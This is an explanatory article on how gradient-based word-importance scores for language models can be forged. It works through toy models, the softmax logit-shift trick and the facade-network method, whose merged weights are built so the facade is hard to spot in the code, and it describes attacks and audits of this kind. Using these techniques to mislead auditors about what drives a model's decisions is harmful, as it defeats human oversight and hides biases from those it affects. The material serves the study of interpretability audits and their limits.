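# How gradient-based word importance in language models can be hidden or forged

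## How gradients are used to score the words of a text, and who might want false scores

Gradient-based importance scoring methods estimate how much each word of a text contributed to a language model's output. They use a calculation from training, where it shows how a neural network's error would change if the network's internal numbers changed slightly. Applied to the input, the same calculation shows how the output would change if each word's numerical representation changed slightly. Words with a larger effect get higher scores, which software usually displays as a heatmap over the text.

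People use saliency maps to check whether a model relies on the right parts of a text. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) showed that whoever builds a model can give irrelevant words high scores while hardly changing the model's predictions. Someone who controls only the text may be able to get a similar effect by rewording it. Both kinds of forgery depend on the short calculation that produces the scores.

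### From a sentence to a score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of numbers, and computes everything else from those vectors.

Suppose a classifier that labels film reviews positive or negative is given the sentence "The plot drags", with each word as one token, and assigns "negative" a probability of 70%. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a chosen label. During training, that label is the correct answer. *AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019), a toolkit for this kind of analysis, uses the model's own prediction instead, because the aim is to explain what the model did, right or wrong. Here the prediction is "negative", so the loss is −ln 0.70, or about 0.36. The gradient of the loss with respect to a token's embedding is a vector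 with one entry for each entry of the embedding, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that embedding entry increases.

An analyst wants one number per token, not a vector. Wang and colleagues define the importance score of token i as

aᵢ = |gᵢ · xᵢ| / (|g₁ · x₁| + … + |gₙ · xₙ|)

where xᵢ is the embedding, gᵢ is the gradient and the dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The division makes the scores of a text sum to 1. With invented embeddings of only two entries (real ones have hundreds or thousands), the sentence works out like this:

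| Token | Embedding (invented) | Gradient (invented) | Dot product | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (0.2, 0.1) | (0.3, −0.1) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| plot | (0.6, −0.4) | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| drags | (−1.0, 0.5) | (0.6, −0.3) | −0.75 | 0.75 |

The dot product for "drags" estimates how the loss would change if the word's embedding shrank to zero. By this estimate, the loss would rise by about 0.75, to 1.11, which would lower the probability of "negative" to 33% and flip the label. Removing "plot" is estimated to have the opposite effect, raising the model's confidence to about 85%. The absolute value discards this difference in direction, so "plot" gets a fairly high score for lowering the model's confidence in its prediction.

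In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) multiply the gradient by a token's embedding to approximate a deletion test, which removes or masks the token and measures how much the prediction changes. A deletion test on a text of n words takes n extra runs of the model, while the gradient version takes one forward and one backward pass. In their experiments, both methods picked the same words for removal.

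The toolkit of Wallace and colleagues scores each word by the length of its gradient vector (the L2 norm), without multiplying by the embedding. In the invented example, the lengths are 0.32, 0.56 and 0.67, so the share of "drags" falls from 75% to 43% with no change to the model or the text. Two honest analysts can therefore publish rather different heatmaps of the same prediction.

The method adapts easily to chatbots and other generative models, which produce tokens instead of picking a label as a classifier does. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes multiplying the gradient of a quantity such as a token's log-probability by the input embeddings. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) uses the next token's logit, the raw number that the model converts into a probability. Each generated token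 has its own set of importance scores for the text before it, and the analyst has to decide how to combine these sets for a whole answer.

### Plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients

The plain gradient method is the calculation just given, which takes a single gradient at the actual input. It has two known weaknesses, and each prompted a variant.

The first weakness is noise. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, looked at image classifiers and found that the gradient can swing sharply between two inputs that look identical to a person. Their remedy was to average it over n copies of the input with random noise added:

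SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × [g(x + ε₁) + … + g(x + εₙ)], with each ε drawn from a normal distribution of standard deviation σ

For images, they preferred noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They judged the results by eye because there was no correct answer to compare with. For text, the noise is added to the embeddings. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, point out that the average of signed gradients is exactly the gradient of a blurred version of the model, but an average of absolute values is not the gradient of any blurred model.

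The second weakness is flatness. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example: a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays level. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the plain method gives x no credit, although x is the only thing that raised the output. Very confident predictions can sit on such plateaus. Integrated Gradients, the method they proposed, adds up gradients along the straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x. For each entry i,

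IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the model's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The score is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole rise. This equality always holds: the scores sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. It concerns signed scores, so it no longer holds once an analyst takes absolute values and rescales them to sum to 1.

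In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over a number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5% of the right total, and used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They advised developers to check the total and add steps if it was off. Wang and colleagues used only 10 steps and reported that other numbers made little difference. Multiplying the gradient by the input is roughly the one-step case with a zero baseline.

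For text, the usual baseline is a row of all-zero embeddings. It corresponds to no actual text, but Sundararajan and colleagues defend it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. The choice of baseline can greatly change the scores, as Sarpong and Commey show with the function x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). Integrated Gradients splits the credit evenly from a baseline of (0, 0) but gives it all to x₂ from (1, 0). Both results satisfy completeness. The original paper also claimed that its axioms single out Integrated Gradients, but later authors found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) supplies four replacement sets of axioms, each of which singles out the method within a class of methods.

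### Input reduction and HotFlip

Two other procedures use gradients without displaying them, and they inherit whatever is wrong with them.

Input reduction removes the lowest-scored token, rescores the rest, and repeats until another removal would change the prediction. "The plot drags" would presumably shrink to "drags". The remaining words should be the ones the prediction depends on, but Feng and colleagues, who introduced the procedure, found that they often made no sense. A reading-comprehension model given the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" still answered correctly when the question was reduced to "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Questions on that task shrank to 2.3 words on average. Nobody had tampered with these models, so a nonsensical reduction is weak evidence of tampering.

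*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) began as an attack that used gradients to find the character swaps most likely to make a classifier err. The version for words estimates the change in loss from replacing one token with another as gᵢ · (x_new − x_old). If "drags" were replaced by a word with the invented embedding (0.9, −0.4), the estimated rise in loss would be 1.41, far more than is needed to flip the label. When used for analysis, the procedure replaces the tokens with the largest gradients first and counts how many replacements it takes to change the prediction. In a demonstration by Wallace and colleagues, replacing "anyone" with "inadequate" in "I would recommend it to anyone!" was enough to change the prediction from positive to negative.

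Some alternatives don't use gradients. LIME fits a simple model to the predictions on many altered copies of the text. SHAP scores each token by its average contribution over many combinations of present and absent tokens, though some versions do use gradients. Attention weights, which a model uses to mix information between tokens, also serve as scores, but *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) lists this practice as debated.

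### Why gradients seemed trustworthy

Faithfulness is the degree to which importance scores reflect what actually drives the model's prediction. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that it should be kept separate from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation. The judge cannot tell whether the explanation is faithful just by reading it, since a person who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

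Gradients had a better claim to faithfulness than most scores. Wang and colleagues give three reasons: gradients depend on all of a model's parameters, they are exact when the model is linear, and they closely approximate any smooth model near the input. In the linear case, if the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), and w₁x₁ is exactly how much the output falls when x₁ is set to zero. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (2022) also supports gradients, with a formal argument. It finds no agreed definition of faithfulness, proposes one, and concludes that rival methods meeting its requirement either match gradient scoring or rely on a worse approximation of the model.

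Gradients describe a language model's behavior only near the given input, because the model is not linear. Deleting a word is a large change, so gradients may not predict its effect. When Feng and colleagues repeatedly removed the least important word from a question, "advertisement" went from the most important word at one step to the least important at the next. They measured importance with deletion tests, so this instability is not limited to gradients. The gradient's dependence on all parameters is also a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because any part of the network can change the scores, including a part that contributes almost nothing to the prediction.

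### The developer and the writer

The people with a reason to exploit this fall into two groups, with very different powers.

A developer controls the weights of the model that outsiders inspect, and can produce false scores by retraining the model or adding to it (altered-model manipulation). Wang and colleagues added to a model by merging in a facade model, a small network with near-uniform outputs and large misleading gradients. The predictions must stay nearly the same, because customers want them and an auditor might compare them. The false scores must also appear on texts the developer has never seen, since the auditor picks the texts.

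False scores let the developer hide which words a model relies on. In a demonstration by Wallace and colleagues, a language model filled a gap in a sentence about someone rushing to the emergency room to see "her patient". Its first guess was "nurse", and the gradient scores highlighted "her" and "emergency". A company selling a hiring model that used pronouns this way would have an obvious motive to shift the score away from them. Engineering false gradients is only worthwhile if the auditor computes the gradients independently. If the auditor accepts the company's own heatmaps, the company can simply make them up.

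Someone who writes a model's input controls only the text. Altered-text manipulation means rewording that input so that its scores change while the prediction stays the same. It works on one text at a time, and the new wording has to seem acceptable to human readers. In one hypothetical case, an applicant might want a screening model's high rating to appear to rest on experience when it actually rests on a planted keyword. In another, someone whose abusive post a filter has caught might want the decision to appear to rest on a harmless word, as grounds for an appeal. Wang and colleagues consider altered inputs unrealistic in many settings, such as misleading a regulator who audits a model's decision on a particular input. That seems right for audits, but less so where the person being judged supplies the text.

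Text is also harder to change unnoticed than an image, whose pixels can shift invisibly. Ebrahimi and colleagues swapped words only for others with similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and left stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of") unchanged. These swaps changed their classifier's prediction for just 2% of the reviews it had classified correctly. They wanted wrong predictions, but a writer who wants false scores faces the same kind of constraint.

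Each adversary produces a kind of counterexample that Jacovi and Goldberg had already described. Under the assumptions they found in the literature, a scoring method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions, or for similar inputs with similar outputs. They also warn that such counterexamples are too easy to find. Any explanation simplifies the model and will fail somewhere, so it is more useful to ask how often and how badly it fails.

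### Measuring a forgery

A forger can promote a token that matters little by raising its score, or hide a token that drives the prediction by lowering its score. Because the scores sum to 1, promoting one token also lowers the others' scores, but it doesn't change their order relative to one another. Suppose a developer raises the dot product for "The" from 0.05 to 4.05 and leaves the others alone. The scores become 81% for "The", 4% for "plot" and 15% for "drags". An auditor who disregards stop words will still find "drags" well ahead of "plot". To hide "drags", the developer would have to bring its own dot product closer to zero. If it changed from −0.75 to −0.05 and the other two kept their original values, "plot" would lead with 67%.

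Two of the three measures that recur in the experiments record how strongly tokens are promoted. P@1 is the share of texts in which the top-scored token is one that the manipulation was meant to promote. Mean attribution is the share of a text's total score that falls on all such tokens combined, averaged over the texts. Both need a comparison with the unaltered model. In Wang and colleagues' unaltered sentiment classifier, for example, a stop word already had the top score under the plain gradient method in 13.9% of texts.

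Rank correlation compares two complete orderings of the same tokens. Spearman's version is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a token's two ranks and n is the number of tokens. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. Moving the last-ranked token to the top lowers the correlation less in a longer text. Doing this with "The" in the three-word sentence gives −0.5, while doing it in a 30-token text, with the other tokens kept in order, gives 0.81. P@1 would count both as complete successes. A low value doesn't prove that scores were forged. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six scoring methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, although nobody had forged the scores.

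## Mathematical results: why a model's predictions do not fix its gradients

The value of a function at a point does not determine its slope there, so two models can make the same predictions and have different gradients. This is more useful to a forger the more the gradients can differ while the predictions stay the same, and for text they can differ almost without limit.

### A small ripple with a steep slope

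Consider an invented model that reads two tokens, each with an embedding of a single number, x₁ and x₂. The honest version outputs f = x₂ and ignores the first token. A forger adds a ripple:

f = x₂ + 0.01 sin(200π x₁)

A sine stays between −1 and 1, so the ripple never moves the output by more than 0.01, but its slope is much larger. The derivative with respect to x₁ is 2π cos(200π x₁), which is 2π, or about 6.28, at the input (1, 1). The derivative with respect to x₂ is 1. Both embeddings equal 1, so multiplying the derivatives by them changes nothing, and token 1 receives 6.28/7.28, or 86%, of the importance. Yet deleting token 1 by setting x₁ to 0 would not change the output.

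The ripple comes from *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020), which adds ε sin(mx) to a model's loss. This changes the loss by at most ε, but it can change the gradient by mε in each input dimension, and the forger can make m arbitrarily large.

Integrated Gradients removes this ripple if the integral is exact. Between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), the ripple completes 100 full waves, whose rises and falls cancel, so token 1 scores 0 and token 2 scores 1. But a computer only samples the path. With 10 evenly spaced steps, every sample lands on the same part of a wave, where the slope is 2π. Token 1 then scores 6.28 and the total is 7.28 instead of 1, which breaks completeness. With 7 steps, the samples land on different parts of the waves and token 1 scores 0 again. Every number of steps that divides 100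 fails, so 20, 50 and 100 steps give the false score, while 30 and 300 do not. Sundararajan and colleagues found that step counts in this range are usually sufficient, but checking the total, as they advise, would expose the failure here.

A second invented model passes that check:

f = x₂ + 0.01 sin(1000(x₁ − x₂))

The ripple is as small as before. On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), x₁ always equals x₂, so the ripple is zero along the whole path but slopes steeply to either side. Integrated Gradients gives the scores (10, −9), whether computed exactly or approximated with any number of steps. The scores sum to 1, as completeness requires, but they are misleading, because deleting token 1 would change the output by only 0.008, while deleting token 2 would lower it by 0.99.

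This second trick is fragile because it needs two tokens with the same embedding. At the input (1, 0.5), the ripple oscillates along the path and token 1 scores about −0.01. To forge Integrated Gradients in general, a developer has to control the slope along the path to every text an auditor might choose. That is harder than tilting the gradient at the texts themselves, which is consistent with experiments that found Integrated Gradients more resistant to manipulation.

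### Texts are isolated points

Both models' outputs differ slightly from the honest model's, and a very precise comparison would show it. With text, even this small difference can disappear. Suppose that every token in the first model has an embedding with two decimals, such as 0.37 or −1.20. Then 200π x₁ is always a whole multiple of 2π, so the sine is zero. The forged model gives exactly the same output as f = x₂ on every possible text, but its slope in x₁ is always 2π.

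Real language models also leave room for gradients to vary while predictions stay the same. A vocabulary is finite and each token has one fixed embedding, so every text is a single point in embedding space with a gap around it. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10⁴⁴ texts of ten tokens, but these are still separate points. The gradient describes how the output would respond to a tiny step into the gap, such as one-thousandth of the way from "drags" to "soars", where no word exists.

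A short construction shows how much freedom this gives. Take a text at the point t and choose any vector v as the desired change in its gradient. Then add to the model the term

b(x) · [v · (x − t)]

where b is a smooth bump that equals 1 close to t and falls to 0 before it reaches any other text. At t the term is zero because x − t is zero, and at every other text it is zero because the bump is. No prediction changes, but the gradient at t changes by exactly v. Repeating this for every text up to the model's maximum length produces a function with the original predictions and any gradients the forger wants.

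Integrated Gradients leaves a little less freedom, because completeness requires its scores to sum to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline. In the second toy model, a term that is zero along the path but has a nonzero gradient perpendicular to it changes how this total is split without changing the total. Two models that agree on all texts may still have different totals, because the all-zero baseline is not a text.

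The construction proves that such a function exists, but not that a language model can compute it. No network is large enough to represent 10⁴⁴ separate bumps. A practical forger needs a more compact function, like the sine, which changes the gradient on every text with one formula.

### What implementation invariance requires

Gradient methods have a property called implementation invariance, which seems to rule all this out. Sundararajan and colleagues require a scoring method to give identical scores to functionally equivalent networks, meaning networks whose outputs are equal for all inputs. Different sets of weights can produce the same function, and the scores should not depend on which set training reached. Gradients meet this requirement because the chain rule gives the same derivative however a network divides the computation into steps. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes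 scores backward through the network by other rules, does not meet it.

The guarantee applies only to models that agree on all inputs. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn state the property as a requirement that attributions depend only on the mapping from the model's domain to its range. The domain here is the whole continuous embedding space, including the gaps that no text reaches. Two models that agree on every text but differ in the gaps are different functions, so the guarantee does not cover them. A gradient depends on how the output changes at points arbitrarily close to the text, so to be sure of matching plain gradients, the models must agree throughout some neighborhood of the text, however small. For Integrated Gradients, they must agree around the entire path from the baseline to the text. An auditor cannot establish either condition by comparing predictions on texts, however many are compared.

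Some importance scores can differ between two models even when their predictions and gradients are identical. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows this with two image classifiers, one that encodes pixels from 0 to 1 and another that encodes them from −1 to 0. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives different scores because the same image is encoded as different numbers. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero also gives different scores because zero stands for a different image in each encoding.

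The equivalent for text would be to add a constant vector to every embedding and subtract it again in the next layer. In the invented example "The plot drags", adding (1, 0) to each embedding in this way does not change the gradients or the prediction, but it changes the dot products from 0.05, 0.20 and −0.75 to 0.35, 0.70 and −0.15. The share of "drags" falls from 75% to about 13%, and "plot" now has the largest share, at 58%. Scores based on the length of the gradient vector would not change. Implementation invariance again does not prevent this, because the two networks compute the same function of the text but different functions of the embeddings.

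### Adding the same function to every class score

Another exact manipulation affects the output end of a classifier. There the softmax function converts the raw score, or logit, fᵢ of each class i into a probability:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Suppose a developer adds the same function q(x) to every raw score. This multiplies each exponential by exp(q), which cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction, so the probabilities stay the same at every point in embedding space, including the gaps. But the gradient of each raw score changes by the gradient of q, which the developer can choose freely. For example, adding 20 times the first entry of the first token's embedding to both class scores for "The plot drags" would raise the dot product for "The" by 4 without changing the prediction.

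Srinivas and Fleuret show that this does nothing to the gradient of the loss. For class i, the loss and its gradient are

ℓᵢ = −fᵢ + ln Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

∇ℓᵢ = −∇fᵢ + Σⱼ pⱼ ∇fⱼ

Adding q contributes −∇q to the first term of the gradient and Σⱼ pⱼ ∇q to the second. The probabilities sum to 1, so the two contributions cancel. Rearranging the gradient shows why:

∇ℓᵢ = −Σⱼ pⱼ ∇(fᵢ − fⱼ)

The loss depends only on differences between class scores, and so do the predictions. A developer who wants to forge loss gradients must therefore add a steep term to those differences, and its value must stay close to zero on real texts to avoid disturbing the predictions, as the ripple's does.

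An auditor who uses raw scores has no such protection. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the attack on VGG19, an image classifier. The attack badly distorted heatmaps that used raw scores but did not change those that used probabilities. Generative language models have the same weakness when an analyst takes the gradient of the next token's logit. A developer could add the same function to every logit in the vocabulary and direct the importance anywhere without changing the model's output. The gradient of the token's log-probability is immune because the log-probability is the loss with its sign reversed. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against interpreting logit gradients at all, and note that much of the research on heatmaps uses them.

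The gradients of ordinary models often look sensible, which is puzzling if predictions constrain them so little. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a model's raw scores also contain an implicit model of what inputs from each class look like, and that gradients make sense when this implicit model fits the real data. They tested this by training image classifiers to have a stronger or weaker fit. Strengthening the fit lowered accuracy from 78% to 72%, and weakening it lowered accuracy to 75%. They then removed the pixels that the gradients ranked as least important. Gradients from the network with the stronger fit were better at identifying pixels that the classifier could do without, and those from the network with the weaker fit were worse. They could not say why ordinary training produces a good fit. If they are right, sensible gradients are a by-product of ordinary training, and accurate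 predictions do not guarantee them.

### How quickly a gradient can turn

The results so far compare two models on one text. Someone who controls only the text faces a fixed model, and needs two inputs with the same output but different gradients. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, prove a limit on how different the gradients can be:

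‖n(p) − n(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, p₀) ≤ βC · d(p, p₀)

Here n is the gradient rescaled to length 1. All inputs with the same output form a surface. The length of the shortest route along this surface from p₀ to p is d, and λ is the surface's sharpest curvature nearby. The gradient is perpendicular to the surface, so it can turn only as fast as the surface bends. On a circle of radius 1, a step of length 0.1 turns the perpendicular by about 6 degrees. On a circle of radius 0.01, a step of 0.03 nearly reverses it.

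The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The network uses softplus units, a smooth version of the more common ReLU units, which output zero for negative numbers and have a sharp kink at zero. The constant β sets how closely softplus imitates the kink, and C depends on the weights.
- The length of the gradient stays above some positive minimum near the two inputs.
- The nearby part of the surface is in one piece.

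As β grows and the units approach ReLU, the right-hand limit grows without bound.

The limit can be too loose to be useful. In the first toy model, moving from (1, 1) to (1.0025, 0.99) keeps the output at 1 but cuts the share of token 1 from 86% to zero. The largest curvature there is about 3,950, so the middle part of the inequality, which holds for any smooth function, allows a change of about 41, even though two vectors of length 1 can't differ by more than 2.

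The limit is also hard to apply to text. A writer cannot make tiny changes, because replacing a word moves the input from one embedding to another, often far away. Two wordings also usually don't produce exactly the same output. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) gives a later limit that does not require equal outputs. The unscaled gradient can change by at most the length of any path between the inputs, multiplied by a ceiling on the model's second derivatives. The paper calculates such a ceiling from the weights of fully connected networks, but that calculation does not cover the attention layers of today's language models. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) derives a similar limit for small neighborhoods and shows that SmoothGrad's averaging caps how fast its scores can change.

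These limits don't constrain a developer, who chooses the weights and therefore the curvature, but they do suggest how much curvature a forgery needs. Suppose that an added term never exceeds ε in size but has slope G at some point, and that its slope changes at a rate of at most H. The slope then needs a distance of at least G/H to fall to zero, and over that distance the term rises by at least G²/(2H). In the other direction from that point, the term falls by at least the same amount. The total change of at least G²/H must fit between −ε and ε, so H must be at least G²/(2ε). In the first toy model this minimum is about 1,970, and the sine term's maximum curvature is twice that.

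A developer can mostly avoid this drawback by keeping the added term small only at the embeddings of actual texts, since nobody sees predictions for the points between them. If every embedding in the toy model were a whole number, f = x₂ + sin(2π x₁) would match f = x₂ on all texts but have a slope of 2π in x₁ at each one. Its second derivative would never exceed 40.

### Freedom off the data surface

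Realistic images occupy only a thin part of the space of possible pixel arrangements, most of which look like static. This leaves room to change a classifier's gradients without changing its predictions on realistic images, even though images lack the gaps that texts have. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, assume that realistic data lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface, or manifold, in a D-dimensional space, where d is much smaller than D, and that the classifier's derivatives are bounded. They prove that for any target set of scores, there is another classifier that agrees with the original everywhere on the surface and whose scores come close to the target. After rescaling so that no score is larger than 0.5, the mean squared error between its scores and the target is at most d/D.

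In the proof, agreement on the surface fixes the derivatives in the d directions along it, and the forger sets the derivatives in the other D − d directions equal to the target. Each fixed direction contributes a squared error of at most 1 and the others contribute none, so the average over all D directions is at most d/D. Anders and colleagues estimated that the surface has about 30 dimensions for small greyscale images with 784 pixels, so the average error would be at most 0.04. The error can still be large in a few places. The theorem covers the raw gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and one form of layer-wise relevance propagation. For Integrated Gradients, Anders and colleagues offer experiments but no proof.

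They left language for future work, but the theorem extends to it easily. A set of isolated points is a zero-dimensional surface, so d = 0. The error limit is then zero, and the forger can match the target exactly, as with the bump construction.

Anders and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simple loan model. A bank scores applicants on gender, coded as 1 for men and −1 for women, and on income, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. These weights are also the gradient, so the gradient reveals the discrimination. The bank then adds a third input, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. For every real applicant, 0.4 × income − taxes equals zero, so the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The weights for gender, income and taxes become 0.9, 400.1 and −1,000, and gender's share of the gradient drops from 90% to less than 0.1%.

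### An accurate description of an odd function

A defender of gradients can argue that they are accurate in all of these examples. In the first toy model, raising x₁ by 0.0001 raises the output by about 0.0006, as a slope of 2π implies. On this view, the gradient correctly describes the function, which the developer made strange. Relatedly, Sundararajan and colleagues found that no empirical test they could think of distinguished a misbehaving model from a misbehaving scoring method.

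The reply is mathematically correct, but it doesn't help an auditor who wants to know whether the bank treats women worse than men. Changing an applicant's gender moves the loan score by 1.8 in both versions of the model. The large weight on income in the altered version describes an applicant who earns more but pays no more tax, and no such applicant exists. Likewise, an auditor of a hiring model wants to know whether the rating would change if "her" became "his". The answer depends only on how the model rates those two texts, so it is the same for any two models that agree on all texts. The gradients of two such models can still mark different words as important, so the auditor can't answer the question from gradients alone.

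According to Sarpong and Commey, gradient methods can answer the causal question of how a prediction would change if someone intervened on a feature, but only under assumptions that users rarely state. For text, the main assumption is that a model behaves similarly between word embeddings and when one word is replaced with another. Honest training may make this roughly true, but a developer who benefits from false scores has an incentive to make it false.

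The reply is stronger when the auditor is asking about the gaps themselves. An adversary can attack an image classifier that has a steep ripple by changing pixels slightly, so a gradient that exposes the ripple is useful. An outsider cannot make such small changes to the input of a language model that accepts only text, but a steep slope can still be a warning to an auditor with access to the weights. In the first toy model, the gradient predicts that deleting token 1 will lower the output by 6.28, but the deletion leaves the output unchanged.

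## Experiments that merge a second network into the model

The forged functions described so far are formulas, but a developer who wants to mislead an auditor has to start from a working language model. Wang and colleagues showed one way to do this in 2020. They combined a facade model with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and developers adapted to tasks such as labeling texts. The merged model got its predictions from BERT and most of its gradients from the facade.

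### Training the facade model

The facade model reads the same text as the original model and produces a raw score for each of the same labels. Its training minimizes this quantity:

−λ · Σⱼ aⱼ − H(g), where the sum runs over the chosen positions j

The chosen positions are those of the tokens that the developer wants to promote. aⱼ is the facade's importance score for token j under the plain gradient method. H is the entropy of the facade's output probabilities g, which measures how evenly they are spread. With two labels, entropy is 0 when one label has a probability of 1, and it peaks at ln 2 (about 0.69) when both have a probability of 0.5. Training therefore raises the scores of the chosen tokens and makes the output probabilities more even.

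Wang and colleagues set λ to 1,000, which gives the first term far more weight than the entropy term. Raising the chosen tokens' share from 98% to 99% lowers the total by 10, while the entropy term can lower it by at most 0.69 on a two-label task, so the outputs could easily have ended up far from uniform. On their own, the facades were about as accurate as guessing, scoring 48.5% and 56.9% on a two-label task and 32.9% and 34.3% on a three-label task. This is weak evidence of uniform outputs, because a network that always gives the same label with great confidence would do about as well. The facades also changed few predictions once they were merged in, which is stronger evidence.

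The objective also does not ensure that the facade's gradients are larger than a given original model's, which they must be to dominate the merged model. The scores aⱼ are shares, so doubling all of the facade's gradients would not change them. Training may still make the gradients large indirectly, since a steeper slope at the chosen token is one way to push its share from 99% toward 100%.

Because aⱼ already contains a gradient, training has to take the gradient of a gradient. For a network with N parameters, the number of second derivatives needed for each chosen position is N times the embedding length, rather than the N² in a complete table. In a hypothetical network with 10 million parameters and embeddings of 256 numbers, that is 2.56 billion for one chosen token instead of 100 trillion. Each facade took one pass through the training data and less than two hours on Nvidia K80 GPUs,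 which were already old in 2020, so the computing cost would not deter a company.

### Joining the two networks

The merged model adds the two networks' raw scores for each label:

merged(x) = original(x) + facade(x)

With two labels, the prediction depends only on D, the difference between the labels' raw scores. The gradient of the loss is −(1 − p) times the gradient of D, where p is the probability of the predicted label. The factor 1 − p is the same for every token, so it cancels when the tokens' importance scores are rescaled to sum to 1. The facade therefore dominates the heatmap if it contributes more to the gradient of D than the original model does, however confident the prediction is.

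In the invented example "The plot drags", the original model gives "negative" a probability of 70%, so D is about 0.85. The dot products of the gradient of D with the three embeddings are −0.17, −0.67 and 2.50. Suppose a facade adds 0.02 to D, and its dot products are −13.33 for "The" and zero for the other two words. The probability of "negative" rises only to 70.4%, but the share of "The" rises from 5% to 81%.

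A developer could simply run the two networks side by side and add their outputs, but the second network would then be easy to see in the code. Wang and colleagues instead merged them layer by layer into one larger network that computes the same sum:

- **Embeddings.** Each token's embedding becomes the original model's 768 numbers followed by the facade's 256, for a total of 1,024.
- **Weight matrices.** The original model's matrix goes in the upper left of a larger matrix and the facade's in the lower right, with zeros everywhere else. This arrangement is called block-diagonal. The zeros prevent either network's numbers from affecting the other's.
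- **Layer normalization.** This step rescales a vector using its own mean and spread. The merged model applies it to the two parts separately, because a shared mean would mix them.
- **Attention.** A transformer such as BERT already runs several attention heads in parallel, so the facade's heads become additional ones.

The merged model combines the two streams only at the output, where it adds their raw scores. In a square weight matrix of the merged model, the zero blocks make up 37.5% of the entries. Wang and colleagues suggested that the merged structure might be hidden but did not study this in depth.

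The experiments also included an optional step before merging, which shrinks the original model's gradients so that they interfere less with the facade's. This step trains the original model for one more pass, minimizing three times the usual task loss plus the sum of |gⱼ · xⱼ| over all tokens. The first term preserves accuracy, and the second penalizes large dot products on the training texts.

### Four tasks and the cost in accuracy

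The experiments used BERT-base, the smaller of the two standard versions of BERT, on four datasets:

- **SST-2** contains sentences from film reviews, which the model labels positive or negative.
- **SNLI** contains pairs of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The model decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. "Two men are shouting" and "two men are quiet" contradict each other.
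- **SQuAD** contains questions about passages, and the model marks the answer in the passage.
- **Biosbias** contains short biographies, which the model labels as describing a surgeon or a physician.

Wang and colleagues tested two facades for each task. One promoted the first token, which tests whether a facade can pick out a position. The other promoted stop words, which tests whether it can recognize a category of words. In the two tasks with paired texts, the first token was the start of the premise or the question.

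The first-token facade had almost no effect on accuracy. Sentiment accuracy rose from 92.7% to 92.8%, and the share of SQuAD answers that matched the reference exactly stayed at 77.0%. The stop-word facade lowered sentiment accuracy to 92.2% and SQuAD exact match to 73.4%. Accuracy on the biographies fell from 95.85% to 95.53% with either facade, a difference of one text in a validation set of 313.

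Models with similar accuracy can still make different predictions. *SoK*, Noppel and Wressnegger's survey of attacks on explanations, distinguishes a forged model's accuracy from its agreement rate, which is how often it gives the same prediction as the original, right or wrong. Two sentiment classifiers with accuracies of 92.7% and 92.2% could disagree on as many as 15.1% of texts if they never erred on the same one. Wang and colleagues measured agreement and found identical predictions for 99% of sentiment texts and 98% of inference pairs. They gave no agreement rate for question answering, but the drop in exact match means the stop-word facade changed at least 3.6% of the answers.

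An auditor who has only the merged model can't make either comparison. A customer who used the earlier version might notice changes in 1% or 2% of decisions, but ordinary updates also change some predictions.

### Effects on the heatmaps

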